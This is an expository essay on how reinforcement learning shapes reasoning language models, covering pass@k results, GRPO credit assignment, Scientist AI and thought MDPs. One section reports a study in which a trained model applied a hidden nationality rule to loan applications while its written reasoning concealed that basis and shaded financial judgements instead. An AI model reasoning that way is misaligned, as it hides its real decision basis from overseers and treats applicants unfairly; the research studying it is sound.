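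Inference and reward maximisation also favour different actions when the environment is random. Suppose a safe action always gives a reward of −5, while a gamble gives 0 one time in ten and −10 otherwise. The gamble's expected reward is −9, so the safe action maximises expected reward. But the exponential of 0 is so much larger than the exponential of −5 that conditioning on optimality, starting from equal odds, favours the gamble by about fifteen to one. The conditioning treats the gamble's lucky outcome as more likely than it is. Levine corrects this with a variational version of the method. The problem doesn't arise when a model only appends tokens to a text, but it would for a model whose web searches and programs have uncertain results.

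### Training without the penalty

The derivation doesn't apply directly to the many recipes for reasoning models that drop the KL penalty. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) removed it from its own training runs, following two earlier recipes. Without the penalty, every policy that always answers correctly is equally good, so the objective no longer singles out the one that keeps the base model's proportions.

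The base model may still influence the trained model. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) reports that explicit KL penalties often give much the same result as stopping training once the model has drifted a given distance from the base model, and that PPO's objective already discourages large steps. If training starts from the base model and ends early, the trained model will usually remain fairly close to it.

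But staying close to the base model is a much weaker requirement than matching the base model conditioned on success. Given 256 attempts at each of the maths problems that Yue and colleagues used for training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen base model solved 67.2 per cent of them. A perfectly conditioned model would solve all of these at the first attempt. After 450 steps of GRPO, the trained model solved 42.5 per cent of the problems at the first attempt. The deflationary argument thus describes where training might end up with a flexible enough network and enough time, and current models are far from that point.

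### What the base model would never write

Conditioning can only redistribute the base model's probability. If the base model would never produce a certain solution, the conditioned model would not either, but a learner that explores might find it. This difference cannot be tested literally, because a language model gives every token some probability and would eventually produce any solution by chance. A practical test is whether training produces solutions that the base model would not reach in a realistic number of attempts.

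Researchers usually measure this with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. The arithmetic is the same as for best-of-n sampling, so a model that solves a problem once in a hundred attempts has a pass@1 of 1 per cent on that problem but a pass@256 of about 92 per cent.

Yue and colleagues compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the usual name for training with an automatic checker. They tested the models on maths, code and visual problems. The trained models scored higher at small $k$, but the base models overtook them as $k$ grew. On Minerva, a maths benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at $k = 128$. In the 450-step run described above, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 9.9 to 42.5 per cent, while pass@256 fell from 67.2 to 64.3 per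 cent.

Results on individual problems show the same pattern. On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19 of those 23 and none of the other seven. In a batch of coding problems, the trained model solved one that its starting model had missed and missed four that the starting model had solved. Distillation from a stronger model, by contrast, raised pass@k well above the base model's at every $k$ tested. Yue and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning makes existing reasoning paths easier to sample and that distillation can introduce new ones.

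Since a model may reach the right number by bad reasoning, they also read the chains of thought for the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the base model had at least one valid chain for 24 of 25 such problems and the trained model for 23 of 25. But one of the two base-model solutions they print as correct, to a problem about residents who own four kinds of item, contains errors. The model gets a negative number of people, writes that this is impossible and starts again, even though it has had no reinforcement learning. It then reaches the right answer, 73, only because two arithmetic slips of 100 cancel out.

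They also measured perplexity, which reflects how unlikely a text is under a model, averaged over its tokens. Under the base model, the trained model's responses had about the same low perplexity as the more typical of the base model's own responses. The test used only two problems, and an average can hide a few decisive tokens that the base model would rarely have written. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) found that such tokens matter a great deal. Its method samples from the base model but substitutes the trained model's top choice wherever the two models' top choices differ, which happened at about 4 per cent of positions. This recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain from reinforcement learning, with a higher pass@256 than the trained model.

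Several later papers dispute the conclusion that training cannot go beyond the base model. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracked individual problems and found that some became solvable during training even though the base model had failed them in all 256 attempts. As training continued, the model stopped solving a growing number of other problems, which offset these gains. Updating only on problems from the group with no successes in eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's on difficult benchmarks, while updating on easier problems could lower it. On this account, the falling totals hide real gains and result from training too long on problems the model can already solve.

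The tables in Yue and colleagues' appendix partly fit this account. One of their six algorithms, Reinforce++, beat the base model's pass@256 by 0.5 points on the training problems and 0.6 points on the held-out ones. For GRPO, pass@256 on the MATH500 benchmark rose from 96.2 to 97.2 per cent, then fell to 95.4 as training continued. These differences are small, but the decline seems to depend on the algorithm and on how long training lasts.

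*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claims that a curriculum, which controls the order or difficulty of the training problems, can take a model beyond what its base model can do. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a review, describes the argument that novel tasks and enough training time let a model discover new solutions. The review's own view is that training mostly improves selection where the base model already succeeds, and may unlock new behaviour near the limit of what that model can do.

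The conditioning account is consistent with a problem moving from no successes in 256 attempts to regular success, since a base model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77 per cent chance of failing all 256. Learning across problems is harder for that account to explain. Suppose a solution needs two unusual steps, each of which the base model takes 1 per cent of the time, so that it finds the whole solution about once in 10,000 attempts. Training might make one step common because it helps on some problems, and the other because it helps on different ones. The model could then solve the new problem routinely without ever having succeeded on it in training. Conditioning each problem's responses on success does not describe this, because it treats the problems separately.

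The losses are also hard to explain under the conditioning account, because perfect conditioning keeps every correct response and discards only wrong ones, so it could never lower pass@k. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) attributes the losses to finite sampling. On problems where the base model is rarely right, training may settle on a common wrong approach before a correct one is sampled.

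Changes in style are another sign that training does more than condition the base model on being right. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, the base model averaged 15.6 different openings across 16 responses to an AIME problem. The trained model averaged 3.2 and consistently began with "Alright, I have this problem". If training only conditioned the base model, this phrase would be as common as it was among the base model's right responses. The base model's openings varied so much that the phrase is very unlikely to have begun nearly all of those responses.

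Conditioning is also different from sharpening, a word that both sides use. Sharpening in the strict sense makes a model's most likely responses more likely, whether or not they are right. Squaring and rescaling the base probabilities in the three-thought example would raise the probability of "answer at once" from 70 to 91 per cent. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* tried this kind of sharpening on the base model and found that it did not consistently reproduce the gain on the AIME.

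A clear result on pass@k would not show whether the trained model has goals. A lack of new solutions would not rule them out, because the maximiser in the example always picks the third thought, which the base model already had, and a person can act for a purpose while choosing only among familiar options. New solutions would not prove purpose either, since distillation produces them by imitation. Evidence from inside the network bears more directly on the question, but so far it is narrow. *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) concludes that RLVR improves arithmetic by changing the distribution of final outputs and leaves the network's internal representations of reasoning errors largely unchanged.

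### Explanations in Scientist AI

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, and his colleagues propose Scientist AI, a design meant to be safer because it keeps explanation separate from reward maximisation. They fear that training AI to maximise reward will produce systems with dangerous goals of their own. Scientist AI would instead propose theories that explain its data and use them to estimate the probability of an answer.

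Scientist AI's reasoning would consist of explanations sampled as hidden variables. The generator would be trained as a GFlowNet, a model that learns to produce things in proportion to their scores, whereas a maximiser may settle on a single high-scoring one. With the products in the three-thought table as scores, a perfect GFlowNet would pick the thoughts 27, 38 and 35 per cent of the time. Bengio and his colleagues want this spread for safety, because if two explanations fit the data equally well and only one implies that an action is harmful, a system that settles on the other will miss the danger. They contrast these explanations with the reasoning of OpenAI's o1 and o3 because the explanations would also have to be coherent, as measured by the joint probability of their statements.

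However, sampling in proportion to a score does not by itself remove goals. The proposal defines a goal-directed agent as one that prefers one outcome in its environment to another, all else being equal. Conditioning a model on getting the right answer builds in a preference, because that outcome is one its developers want and has not yet happened. Inferring the cause of an observed fever uses the same algebra but builds in no preference, because it conditions on a fact. The 2025 paper acknowledges part of this problem, saying that changing a GFlowNet's temperature can turn it into an approximate optimiser and that sampling high-probability plans might mimic reward maximisation.

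The later paper *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts more weight on how training works. It requires training to be "consequence-invariant", meaning that the objective and the updates may depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior, and never on what happens after anyone uses a prediction. This excludes reinforcement learning that rewards a model for future states of the world. A component called the Explainer proposes statements much as a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, and a Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true and averages over them. Any agency the system needs comes from separate code, which developers can inspect and the Predictor checks for possible harm.

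Bengio and colleagues prove a bound on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but the proof assumes, among other things, that dangerous Predictors are rare to begin with. They specify requirements for preparing the dataset but do not give a finished algorithm. They also accept that others could use the Predictor as part of an agent.

R1-Zero's training would not meet their standard, since its updates depend on responses the model has just written and not on a fixed dataset. Yet rewarding a model for matching a reference answer is very different from rewarding it for changing the world. The Explainer's statements are supposed to make predictions more accurate, so training that favours useful explanations would also select them for their effect, though only on the system's own predictions.

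## Whether training favours tokens for their effects

A token can become more common during training because it helps the model reach right answers, or because it happened to appear in responses that were right for other reasons. Training selects the token for its effects only in the first case. Averaged over many responses, GRPO does not reinforce the two kinds of token equally, although it gives every token within a single response the same advantage. Mishra, Chakraborty and Kapusuzoglu (2026), in *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization*, echo Kambhampati's complaint about this shared advantage, noting that when a response succeeds because of one correct step, even irrelevant preamble and filler are "reinforced equally".

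### The average update at one point in the text

Given a prefix $s$ (the prompt and everything the model has written so far), the model draws the next token $a$ with probability $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, finishes the response and receives a reward $R$. REINFORCE then multiplies the gradient of the token's log-probability by $R - b$, where $b$ is a baseline that doesn't depend on this response.

First average over everything that might follow $a$. The average of $R$ is the action value $Q(s,a)$. Then average over the tokens the model might have drawn, using the fact that $\pi \nabla \log \pi = \nabla \pi$:

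$$\sum_a \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,\big(Q(s,a) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \sum_a \big(Q(s,a) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

The probabilities always add up to 1, so their gradients add up to zero, and any other constant can replace $b$ without changing the sum. Choosing $V(s)$ turns the difference into the advantage $A(s,a)$ and gives

$$\sum_a A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(a \mid s).$$

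Each token now has its own advantage instead of the shared one. The network assigns every token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. If training could adjust the scores at this prefix alone, the average change in the score of token $a$ would be proportional to $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)\,A(s,a)$. GRPO's baseline, the group mean, includes the response's own reward, but this only shrinks the average update by a constant factor.

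Suppose the model has just written that 17 × 4 is 58. It continues with "wait" 20 per cent of the time, and 60 per cent of those continuations reach the correct answer. It continues with "so" the other 80 per cent of the time, and 10 per cent of those reach the correct answer. The value of the prefix is 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.2, so "wait" has an advantage of +0.4 and "so" has an advantage of −0.1. The average changes in their scores are proportional to +0.08 and −0.08. If both continuations led to correct answers equally often, both changes would be zero.

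Training leaves a filler word's score unchanged on average, because rewarding a right response also lowers the scores of words the model could have written instead. Suppose the model writes "now" 30 per cent of the time and "next" 70 per cent, and half the responses are right either way. With a reward of 1 and no baseline, a right response containing "now" raises that word's score by 0.7, and a right response containing "next" lowers it by 0.3. Right responses containing "now" make up 15 per cent of all responses, and those containing "next" make up 35 per cent, so the average change in the score of "now" is 0.15 × 0.7 − 0.35 × 0.3 = 0.

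The cancellation depends on treating every alternative at a prefix the same way. Uniform credit does this automatically, but some refinements may not. *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit* (2026), for example, proposes smaller weights for tokens with higher "counterfactual sensitivity". If these weights differ between "now" and "next", the pushes may no longer balance, and the probability of a useless word can drift in one direction.

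### Why the average measures a causal effect

A word can be associated with success without causing it, because something else may produce both. This can't happen at a fixed prefix, where the sampling program picks the token with a random number, so comparing "wait" with "so" is like running a randomised trial with groups of unequal size. Even if an answer is in some sense already settled in the network's internal state, that state depends only on the prefix and is the same whichever token the program draws. *Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) accordingly interprets the advantage as a causal effect, as does *Skill or Luck?* (2024). On average, then, outcome training is sensitive to what each token leads to, which is the central part of Butlin's condition for agency.

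A token's effect is relative to the other tokens the model might draw, so a token of average value can still lose probability when a better alternative gains it. The effect also depends on how the model currently continues, so even an excellent opening counts as harmful if the model usually continues it badly.

Even when credit at each prefix is causal, useless words can become more common overall. For example, half of a model's responses might open carefully and succeed 90 per cent of the time, while the other half open hastily and succeed 30 per cent of the time. Later in each response the model writes either "therefore" or "thus". The choice makes no difference to the answer, but "therefore" appears in 80 per cent of careful responses and 20 per cent of hasty ones. Responses with "therefore" are then right 78 per cent of the time and those with "thus" 42 per cent. The average update to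 "therefore" after either opening is still zero. But training favours the careful opening, and as that opening takes over, "therefore" goes from half of all responses to 80 per cent of them. The word becomes more common because it accompanies success, although its probability after either opening has not changed.

### Small groups and text that never recurs

Training uses samples, so chance can favour a useless token when the sample is small. Suppose one response in a group of four is right, and GRPO, without dividing by the standard deviation, assigns advantages of +0.75 to the right response and −0.25 to each wrong one. A filler word's score rises by 0.75 ÷ 4, or about 0.19, if it opens only the right response, and falls by about 0.06 if it opens only one of the wrong ones. The second case is three times as likely, so the changes balance in the long run, but the score can drift considerably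 in any particular run before they do.

Sullivan and Koller (2025), in *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model*, prove a version of the central result for a single group. They assume that all tokens have equal weight and that the model is updated once per batch. GRPO's objective is then identical to one that credits each shared opening with the mean reward of the responses that begin with it. In their example, six responses have a mean reward of 0.42. Three of them share an opening, and their rewards are 1, 0 and 0, a mean of 0.33. The opening therefore has a negative advantage, and its probability falls even though the best response starts with it.

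They count this as a flaw because it can stop a model from learning a good continuation. They tested it by training a small GPT-2 model to take four left-or-right turns through a tree. One path gave a reward of 1, the seven others with the same first turn gave −1, and the remaining eight gave 0.7. If the model picks its later turns at random, the first turn towards the best path gives an average reward of −0.75. Over the last 50 training steps, models trained with GRPO never took that path, although they had found it early on. Models trained with a variant that gives shared openings less weight took it 75 per cent of the time. GRPO's updates correctly reflected the effect of the first turn given how the model was choosing its later turns, but they steered the model away from the best path.

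Sullivan and Koller found some overlap in all but 12 of 6,700 real groups of six responses. But a group counts as overlapping if just two of its responses share a few opening words, so the figure is little evidence of overlap deep inside a long chain of thought. A prefix of a thousand tokens will practically never recur, so the model doesn't sample a second time from the same point.

Learning can still average over many draws because the same parameters produce the next token in every context. If "wait" helps after many different mistakes, the updates from those contexts add up, while the random updates to filler tend to cancel out. However, a change that makes "wait" more likely after a mistake may also make it more likely after a correct line. Later updates will reverse this if the extra "wait" does harm there, but if it has no effect, they will not remove it on average.

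Mishra and colleagues found signs that these updates can be coarse. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on GSM8K and compared the gradients from different responses to the same question. Even with eight responses, the gradients lay mostly along about two directions. A single question therefore can't adjust thousands of tokens independently, and training needs many different questions to separate useful words from the words that appear with them.

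### Length, spread and older samples

GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards is less of a problem here than its division by the length of the response. When rewards are 0 or 1, dividing by the standard deviation changes how much each question counts but not the direction of a token's average update. Dividing by length does change the direction, because a token can then affect the update by making the response longer.

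*RL in Name Only?* describes this length bias, whose direction depends on the prefix. When the prefix makes a right answer less likely than average, filler that lengthens the response reduces the penalty on each token, so the filler becomes more likely even though it doesn't change the chance of a right answer. When the prefix makes a right answer more likely than average, the same filler reduces the reward on each token and becomes less likely.

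Reusing samples causes a different mismatch, because the token ratios don't correct for the continuations, which come from the older model. The update to "wait" therefore reflects what the word led to under that model, which may differ from what it leads to now. Clipping also disturbs the balance between upward and downward pushes, though usually in a harmless direction. If a useless word has become too likely since sampling, clipping removes the upward pushes from correct responses and keeps the downward pushes from incorrect ones.

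### Vestigial reasoning

A token can lose its effect as the model improves. Early in training, a model may need to write out 17 × 4 = 68 before it can give the total. If the network later learns to compute the product internally, writing it down no longer changes the answer. The average update to the written step is then zero, so training neither reinforces it further nor removes it. Questions that the model always gets right also stop contributing to training, so the model tends to keep whatever habits it has at that point.

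*Vestigial reasoning in RL*, a 2025 post on the forum LessWrong, argues that reasoning models often write text that doesn't help them, and compares this text to vestigial organs. It says training reinforced the text because it correlated with reward, whether or not it caused the right answer. The test case comes from *Do models say what they learn?*, in which Andy Arditi and colleagues trained a model to assess loan applications. They describe that research as preliminary.

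Arditi and his colleagues used GRPO to train a 7-billion-parameter Qwen chat model to assess applications. Each application gave the person's age, gender, education, job, income, expenses and nationality, which was American or Canadian with equal probability. The model wrote its reasoning and then a recommendation. The main reward was for approving Canadians and rejecting Americans, whatever their finances. The model learned this rule within about 150 steps and followed it on 99.5 per cent of 2,000 new applications.

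Nationality appeared in 43.9 per cent of the model's responses, against 42.8 per cent before training, mostly in summaries of the application and never as a reason. The assessment of the rest of the application did change. The response for a 65-year-old Canadian whose expenses exceeded his income by $1,090 described the deficit as a minor concern, while the response for an otherwise identical American described a high risk of default.

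For the LessWrong post, Arditi then made the trained model give its recommendation without reasoning first. It followed the nationality rule 73.6 per cent of the time with the original prompt and 81.3 per cent with a prompt that didn't ask for reasoning. The post concludes that the reasoning is vestigial and attributes the drop to the unfamiliar format. That reading is generous, because a model that ignored nationality would score about 50 per cent. Without its reasoning, the model kept only 48 per cent of its margin over chance with the original prompt and 63 per cent with the adjusted one. The higher score with the adjusted prompt suggests that format explains part of the drop, but nobody has shown that it explains all of it.

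Arditi and his colleagues had already run a more telling test on 1,200 responses in which the reasoning didn't mention nationality. They changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt and left the reasoning as it was. About 85 per cent of the recommendations stayed the same. If the model had been ignoring its reasoning and reading nationality straight from the prompt, nearly all would have flipped. In a follow-up in the comments on *Do models say what they learn?*, the model could add to the original reasoning before answering, and 75 per cent of the recommendations still stayed the same.

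The model can partly do without its reasoning, but when the reasoning is there, it largely determines the recommendation. The word "vestigial" fits only the first of these findings. A sentence that plays down a Canadian's deficit makes approval more likely, so training can favour it for that effect even though it hides the real basis of the decision.

The post's stronger evidence for correlation is a pattern across different reward rules. Before training, Arditi and his colleagues measured whether using an attribute in the reasoning correlated with right answers. After training, the model tended to make more use of attributes that had correlated with right answers and less use of those that had correlated with wrong ones. For example, one perverse rule approves only applicants whose expenses exceed their income. The untrained model would treat a surplus as a good sign and recommend approval,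 which is wrong under this rule. Responses that ignore or play down income do better, so training reinforces them.

But selection for effects also predicts this pattern. Praising a surplus leads the model to approve, and under the perverse rule the model loses the reward when it approves. The correlation exists because the reasoning influences the recommendation, so the pattern is consistent with both explanations.

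The claim that reasoning spreads because it correlates with reward is therefore right about how often a phrase appears, but the average update at a given point does not reward correlation. A phrase can become common by following a useful opening, by sharing parameters with a useful habit, or by luck in small groups, and it can remain after it stops being useful. A length penalty would make useless text reduce the reward, and the post accepts that this would probably remove vestigial reasoning. It advises against the penalty because the model might learn to hide more meaning in fewer words.

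### Errors in the intermediate steps

If an arithmetic slip halfway through a solution lowers the chance of a right answer, outcome training should make such slips rarer even if no one checks for them. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) looked for this effect in *Local Coherence or Global Validity?*. They used the same group's usual setting, a half-billion-parameter Qwen-2.5 model trained with GRPO on GSM8K. GPT-4o translated each response into first-order logic, a formal language for statements and inferences, and labelled false premises, false rules, calculation errors and badly formatted answers. They counted a response as coherent if it had none of these errors.

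About 85 per cent of the trained model's solutions were coherent on problems that only it solved. This rose to 96 per cent on problems that both models solved, which was higher than for the untrained model. Samineni and colleagues found it surprising that training improved steps it didn't reward directly. This is much less surprising given that, on average, the update credits a step through the answers it leads to.

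The measurements are weak, though. GPT-4o's labels agreed with human ones only 57.8 per cent of the time on a test set where half the responses had no errors, so always answering "no errors" would have scored 50 per cent. The team also scored coherence only when the final answer was correct, so the untrained model's score on the newly solved problems is 0 per cent by definition. The best evidence is therefore the comparison on problems that both models solved.

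The experiment measures coherence only in solutions with correct answers, which also weakens the paper's conclusion that training improves coherence without necessarily producing correct solutions. The distinction between coherence and correctness is still sound, because a chain of steps can be free of the listed errors without being a valid proof. An outcome reward favours validity only as far as validity affects the answer.

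### Estimating a step's effect more directly

The average update may favour useful tokens but still be too small relative to its noise to learn from. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (Fu, Frans and colleagues, 2026) analyses a task with $n$ parts, each of which the model solves with probability $p$ once it has solved the earlier ones. If only complete success earns a reward, the signal-to-noise ratio of the update shrinks in proportion to $p^{n/2}$. With $p = 0.9$, going from 10 parts to 100 reduces it more than a hundredfold. Averaging reduces noise only with the square root of the sample size, so making up for this would take over 10,000 times as many responses. A token that helps with the third part is still useful, but possible failures on the other parts make its effect on the reward hard to detect.

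One remedy is to use a value model, as PPO does. The change in predicted value when the model adds a token estimates that token's effect. *VAPO* (2025), from ByteDance, applies this to long chains of thought. A 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way scored 60 on the 2024 AIME. The same base model had scored 47 when DeepSeek trained it with its R1-Zero method, and 50 when trained with DAPO, a refinement of GRPO.

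Plain PPO scored 5. Its value model started out biased, and its usual settings make credit decay by 5 per cent per token, so almost none reaches the start of a long response. The model stopped reasoning and answered directly. VAPO first trains the value model on completed responses, then removes the decay when training it, and adjusts the decay to the length of the response when training the language model. The score fell to 11 without the first step and to 33 without the second. These results support Zheng and colleagues' worry that value models are hard to get right, but not their suspicion that reliable ones may be impossible. The ten-point lead over DAPO doesn't measure the effect of better credit alone, because VAPO also includes other changes, such as extra imitation of correct responses, which added about six points.

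Fu and colleagues use a reference solution instead of a value model. They extract its intermediate results, such as a lemma or a quantity that the answer depends on. They cut the model's response into segments and reward each segment for the number of new results it reaches. If the response reaches the answer another way, it gets credit for all the results it bypassed. A correct response therefore always gets the maximum reward, so the best policies are the same as with an outcome reward, as long as some policy can solve the task every time.

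They tested the method on synthetic maths problems with a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model. The length of the shortest solution sets the difficulty, and the table gives the percentage of problems solved.

| Training signal | Length 8 | Length 16 | Length 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 13.4 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Right answer only | 68.4 | 8.4 | 9.1 |
| Logical consistency of each segment | 32.9 | 7.5 | 8.0 |
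| Results reached, one score per response | 75.8 | 33.4 | 8.9 |
| Results reached, one score per segment | 65.2 | 41.5 | 19.1 |

The last two rows use the same information and differ only in where the credit goes. Crediting segments separately more than doubled the success rate on the longest problems but lowered it on the shortest. Rewarding segments for logical consistency did worse than an outcome reward at every length, which suggests that a step's effect on progress is a better guide than whether it looks correct by itself.

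Gains on real maths problems were smaller. First-attempt accuracy on the training problems was 25.8 per cent, against 20.3 with GRPO, but GRPO was ahead on the 2025 AIME by 56.0 to 53.5.

Progress towards a reference solution is also only a proxy for a segment's effect. Fu and colleagues tuned their judge, a Gemini model, so that its count of results reached would rise with the measured chance of finishing the problem from that point. The match was good but imperfect, with a rank correlation of 0.856. Because a failed response keeps its partial credit, training can favour a segment for reaching a result that never leads to a right answer. The judge must also read the reasoning to award this credit, which OpenAI tells developers to avoid in its guidelines.

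## Why training keeps thinking tokens that earn no reward

When the reward depends only on the answer, a reasoning token earns no reward of its own and changes nothing outside the text. R1-Zero still learned to write thousands of these tokens per response. The same puzzle arose before reasoning models, with agents that could write notes to themselves or take time to compute before acting.

### Notes, computations and thoughts

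*Learning Policies with External Memory*, by Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, gives a reinforcement learning agent actions that write to a memory it can later read. In one of the paper's test problems, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point but cannot sense whether it is loaded. Between the two points, the right direction depends on whether the cart is loaded, so no rule based only on what it currently senses will work. The paper adds one bit of memory to what the cart observes, along with two actions that set and clear the bit, so the cart can record which end it visited last. Setting the bit doesn't move the cart or earn any reward, so it is worth doing only because it helps the cart drive the right way later.

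Setting the bit also takes a time step, which shrinks later rewards if they are discounted. Peshkin and colleagues suggest leaving the memory actions undiscounted. *The act of remembering* (2020) defines such memories generally as a set of memory states, a set of writing actions and a rule for how each action changes the memory.

A separate line of work concerns when computing is worth the time. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) traces it to 1968, when Matheson and I. J. Good independently proposed choosing computations by their expected benefit to a decision. Russell and Wefald later developed this into the value of computation. *Learning to select computations* (2017) defines it as the expected improvement in the decision minus a penalty for computing, assuming the agent continues optimally. A rational agent keeps computing while some computation has positive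 value, then acts. *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applies the idea to chains of thought.

For example, suppose an agent must choose between a sure 0 and a gamble that is equally likely to be worth 1.5 or −1.5. If it chooses without computing, it can expect 0 from either option. It can also compute the gamble's value first, which subtracts 0.2 from whatever it gets. It then takes the gamble if the value is 1.5 and the sure 0 otherwise, which averages 0.75, or 0.55 after the subtraction. The computation is worth 0.55 even though it changes neither option. Hay and colleagues also show that an agent that looks only one computation ahead tends to stop too early, because it often takes several computations to change the agent's choice.

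The version for language models arrived with ReAct. Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *ReAct*, enlarged an agent's action space from $\mathcal{A}$, which contained actions such as searching Wikipedia, to

$$\hat{\mathcal{A}} = \mathcal{A} \cup \mathcal{L},$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the space of language. An action in $\mathcal{L}$ is a thought. It "does not affect the external environment", brings back no observation, and only lengthens the context that the model reads next. In the prompts that *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) examines, the reply to a thought is simply "OK".

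Yao and his co-authors ran their main experiments without reinforcement learning. They gave PaLM, a frozen 540-billion-parameter model, a few worked examples. Adding thoughts to its actions raised its accuracy from 58.9 to 60.9 per cent on a fact-checking test, and from 25.7 to 27.4 per cent on questions that require several facts. These thoughts were formally actions, but no reward had selected them. Yao and his co-authors expected learning in the enlarged action space to be difficult because language is unlimited, and thought it would require "strong language priors".

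### The thought MDP

Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, ask when an agent would learn to think purely because of the rewards that follow. "Model-free" means that the agent learns without a model that predicts what the environment will do. Their thought MDP extends the ordinary decision process with thinking states and thought actions. At each step, the policy sees an environment state $s$ and a thinking state $\tau$, and chooses one action of either kind:

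- An environment action can change $s$ and earn a reward, and leaves $\tau$ as it was.
- A thought action can change $\tau$, leaves $s$ as it was, and earns nothing.

Unlike the cart, this agent already sees everything relevant about its environment, so its thoughts don't supply missing information. They matter because the policy may behave differently in different thinking states.

Hanna and Corrado assume that each thought has one definite result and that the agent can reach a positive reward from any state. They also rule out negative rewards, since an agent could otherwise keep thinking to postpone a penalty. They apply the same discount $\gamma$ to every step, including each thought. They also assume that the environment waits while the agent thinks, which is reasonable for writing text but not for driving a car.

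To apply this to a language model, they classify each token by whether it affects how the response is scored. If a program checks only the final number in the earlier response "12 + 2 = 14", then "14" is an environment action and the four tokens before it are thought actions. Those four tokens also make up the thinking state when the model writes "14". For DeepSeek-R1, the thought actions are the tokens between the thinking tags.

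Real training only approximates a thought MDP, partly because whether a token is a thought action or an environment action depends on the grader. R1's later training rewarded the share of words in the target language, so its reasoning tokens could earn reward directly. GRPO also blurs the distinction because it divides by response length, so every extra token changes the weight of the response.

The thought MDP also leaves open whether the context window is part of the agent. Peshkin and his co-authors put the memory bits outside the learning agent, while Hanna and Corrado describe the thinking state as the agent's own. The learning problem is the same either way, because a thought MDP is an ordinary MDP whose state is the pair $(s, \tau)$.

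### Why an optimal policy never thinks

Hanna and Corrado's Proposition 4 says that an optimal policy never takes a thought action. Suppose that one did, in environment state $s$ and thinking state $\tau$. It can't think forever, because thoughts earn nothing and a positive reward is within reach. After some number $k$ of thoughts, it must arrive at a thinking state $\tilde{\tau}$ in which it acts, so

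$$v(s, \tau) = \gamma^k\, v(s, \tilde{\tau}).$$

Consider a second policy that, starting from $\tau$, immediately does what the original would have done from $\tilde{\tau}$ onwards. The environment doesn't depend on the thinking state, so the second policy gets the same rewards $k$ steps earlier. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and two thoughts, skipping them raises the value by a factor of $1/0.81$, or about 1.23. The original policy was therefore not optimal.

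Optimal agents do compute in the work on metareasoning, because that work limits what they know. The agent with the gamble doesn't know what the gamble is worth and can only find out by computing. The thought MDP sets no such limit, so a policy can be any assignment of actions to states, including one that immediately gives the right answer to every question.

### When a thought pays

An agent that starts with a poor policy can still benefit from thinking. Hanna and Corrado analyse policy iteration, an idealised form of training that alternates between two steps. It calculates the value of every state under the current policy, and then changes the policy to take whichever action looks best according to those values. In state $(s, \tau)$, an action $x$ is worth

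$$q(s, \tau, x) = \begin{cases} r(s, x) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[v(s', \tau)\big] & \text{if } x \text{ is an environment action,} \\ \gamma\, v(s, \tau') & \text{if } x \text{ is a thought action leading to } \tau'. \end{cases}$$

Suppose that the policy currently acts in $(s, \tau)$ and policy iteration replaces that action with a thought. The thought must then be worth more than every environment action, including the current one, whose worth is $v(s, \tau)$. So

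$$v(s, \tau) < \gamma\, v(s, \tau') < v(s, \tau').$$

Training selects a thought only if it leads to a thinking state from which the current policy does better by enough to make up for the delay (Theorem 5).

For example, an agent might have to answer one question, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and a discount factor of 0.9. Thinking improves its chances of answering correctly as follows.

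| Thoughts before answering | Chance of a right answer | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.30 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.540 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.527 |

The agent does best to think once. A second thought would raise its chance of success from 0.6 to 0.65, but discounting for the extra step reduces the value to 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, which is less than the 0.6 it gets by answering after the first. The agent stops thinking when the discount for another step outweighs the gain in its chance of success.

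If training improves the direct answer until it is right 60 per cent of the time, but thinking first is still worth 0.54, the agent does better by answering directly. Answering directly becomes better as soon as its success rate passes 54 per cent. If training also raises the chance of success after one thought to 0.7, thinking first is worth 0.63 and the agent still does it.

Because the theorem compares values under the current policy, a chain whose first step is useless by itself takes longer to learn, and policy iteration learns it from the end backwards. Suppose the chances of success after zero, one and two thoughts were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6. In the first round of policy iteration, an agent that has already had one thought learns to have another, which is worth 0.54. An agent that hasn't started still prefers to answer immediately, which is worth 0.3, because one thought followed by an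 answer is worth only 0.27. In the second round, the first thought leads to a state worth 0.54, so having that thought is worth 0.486 and the agent now prefers it to answering.

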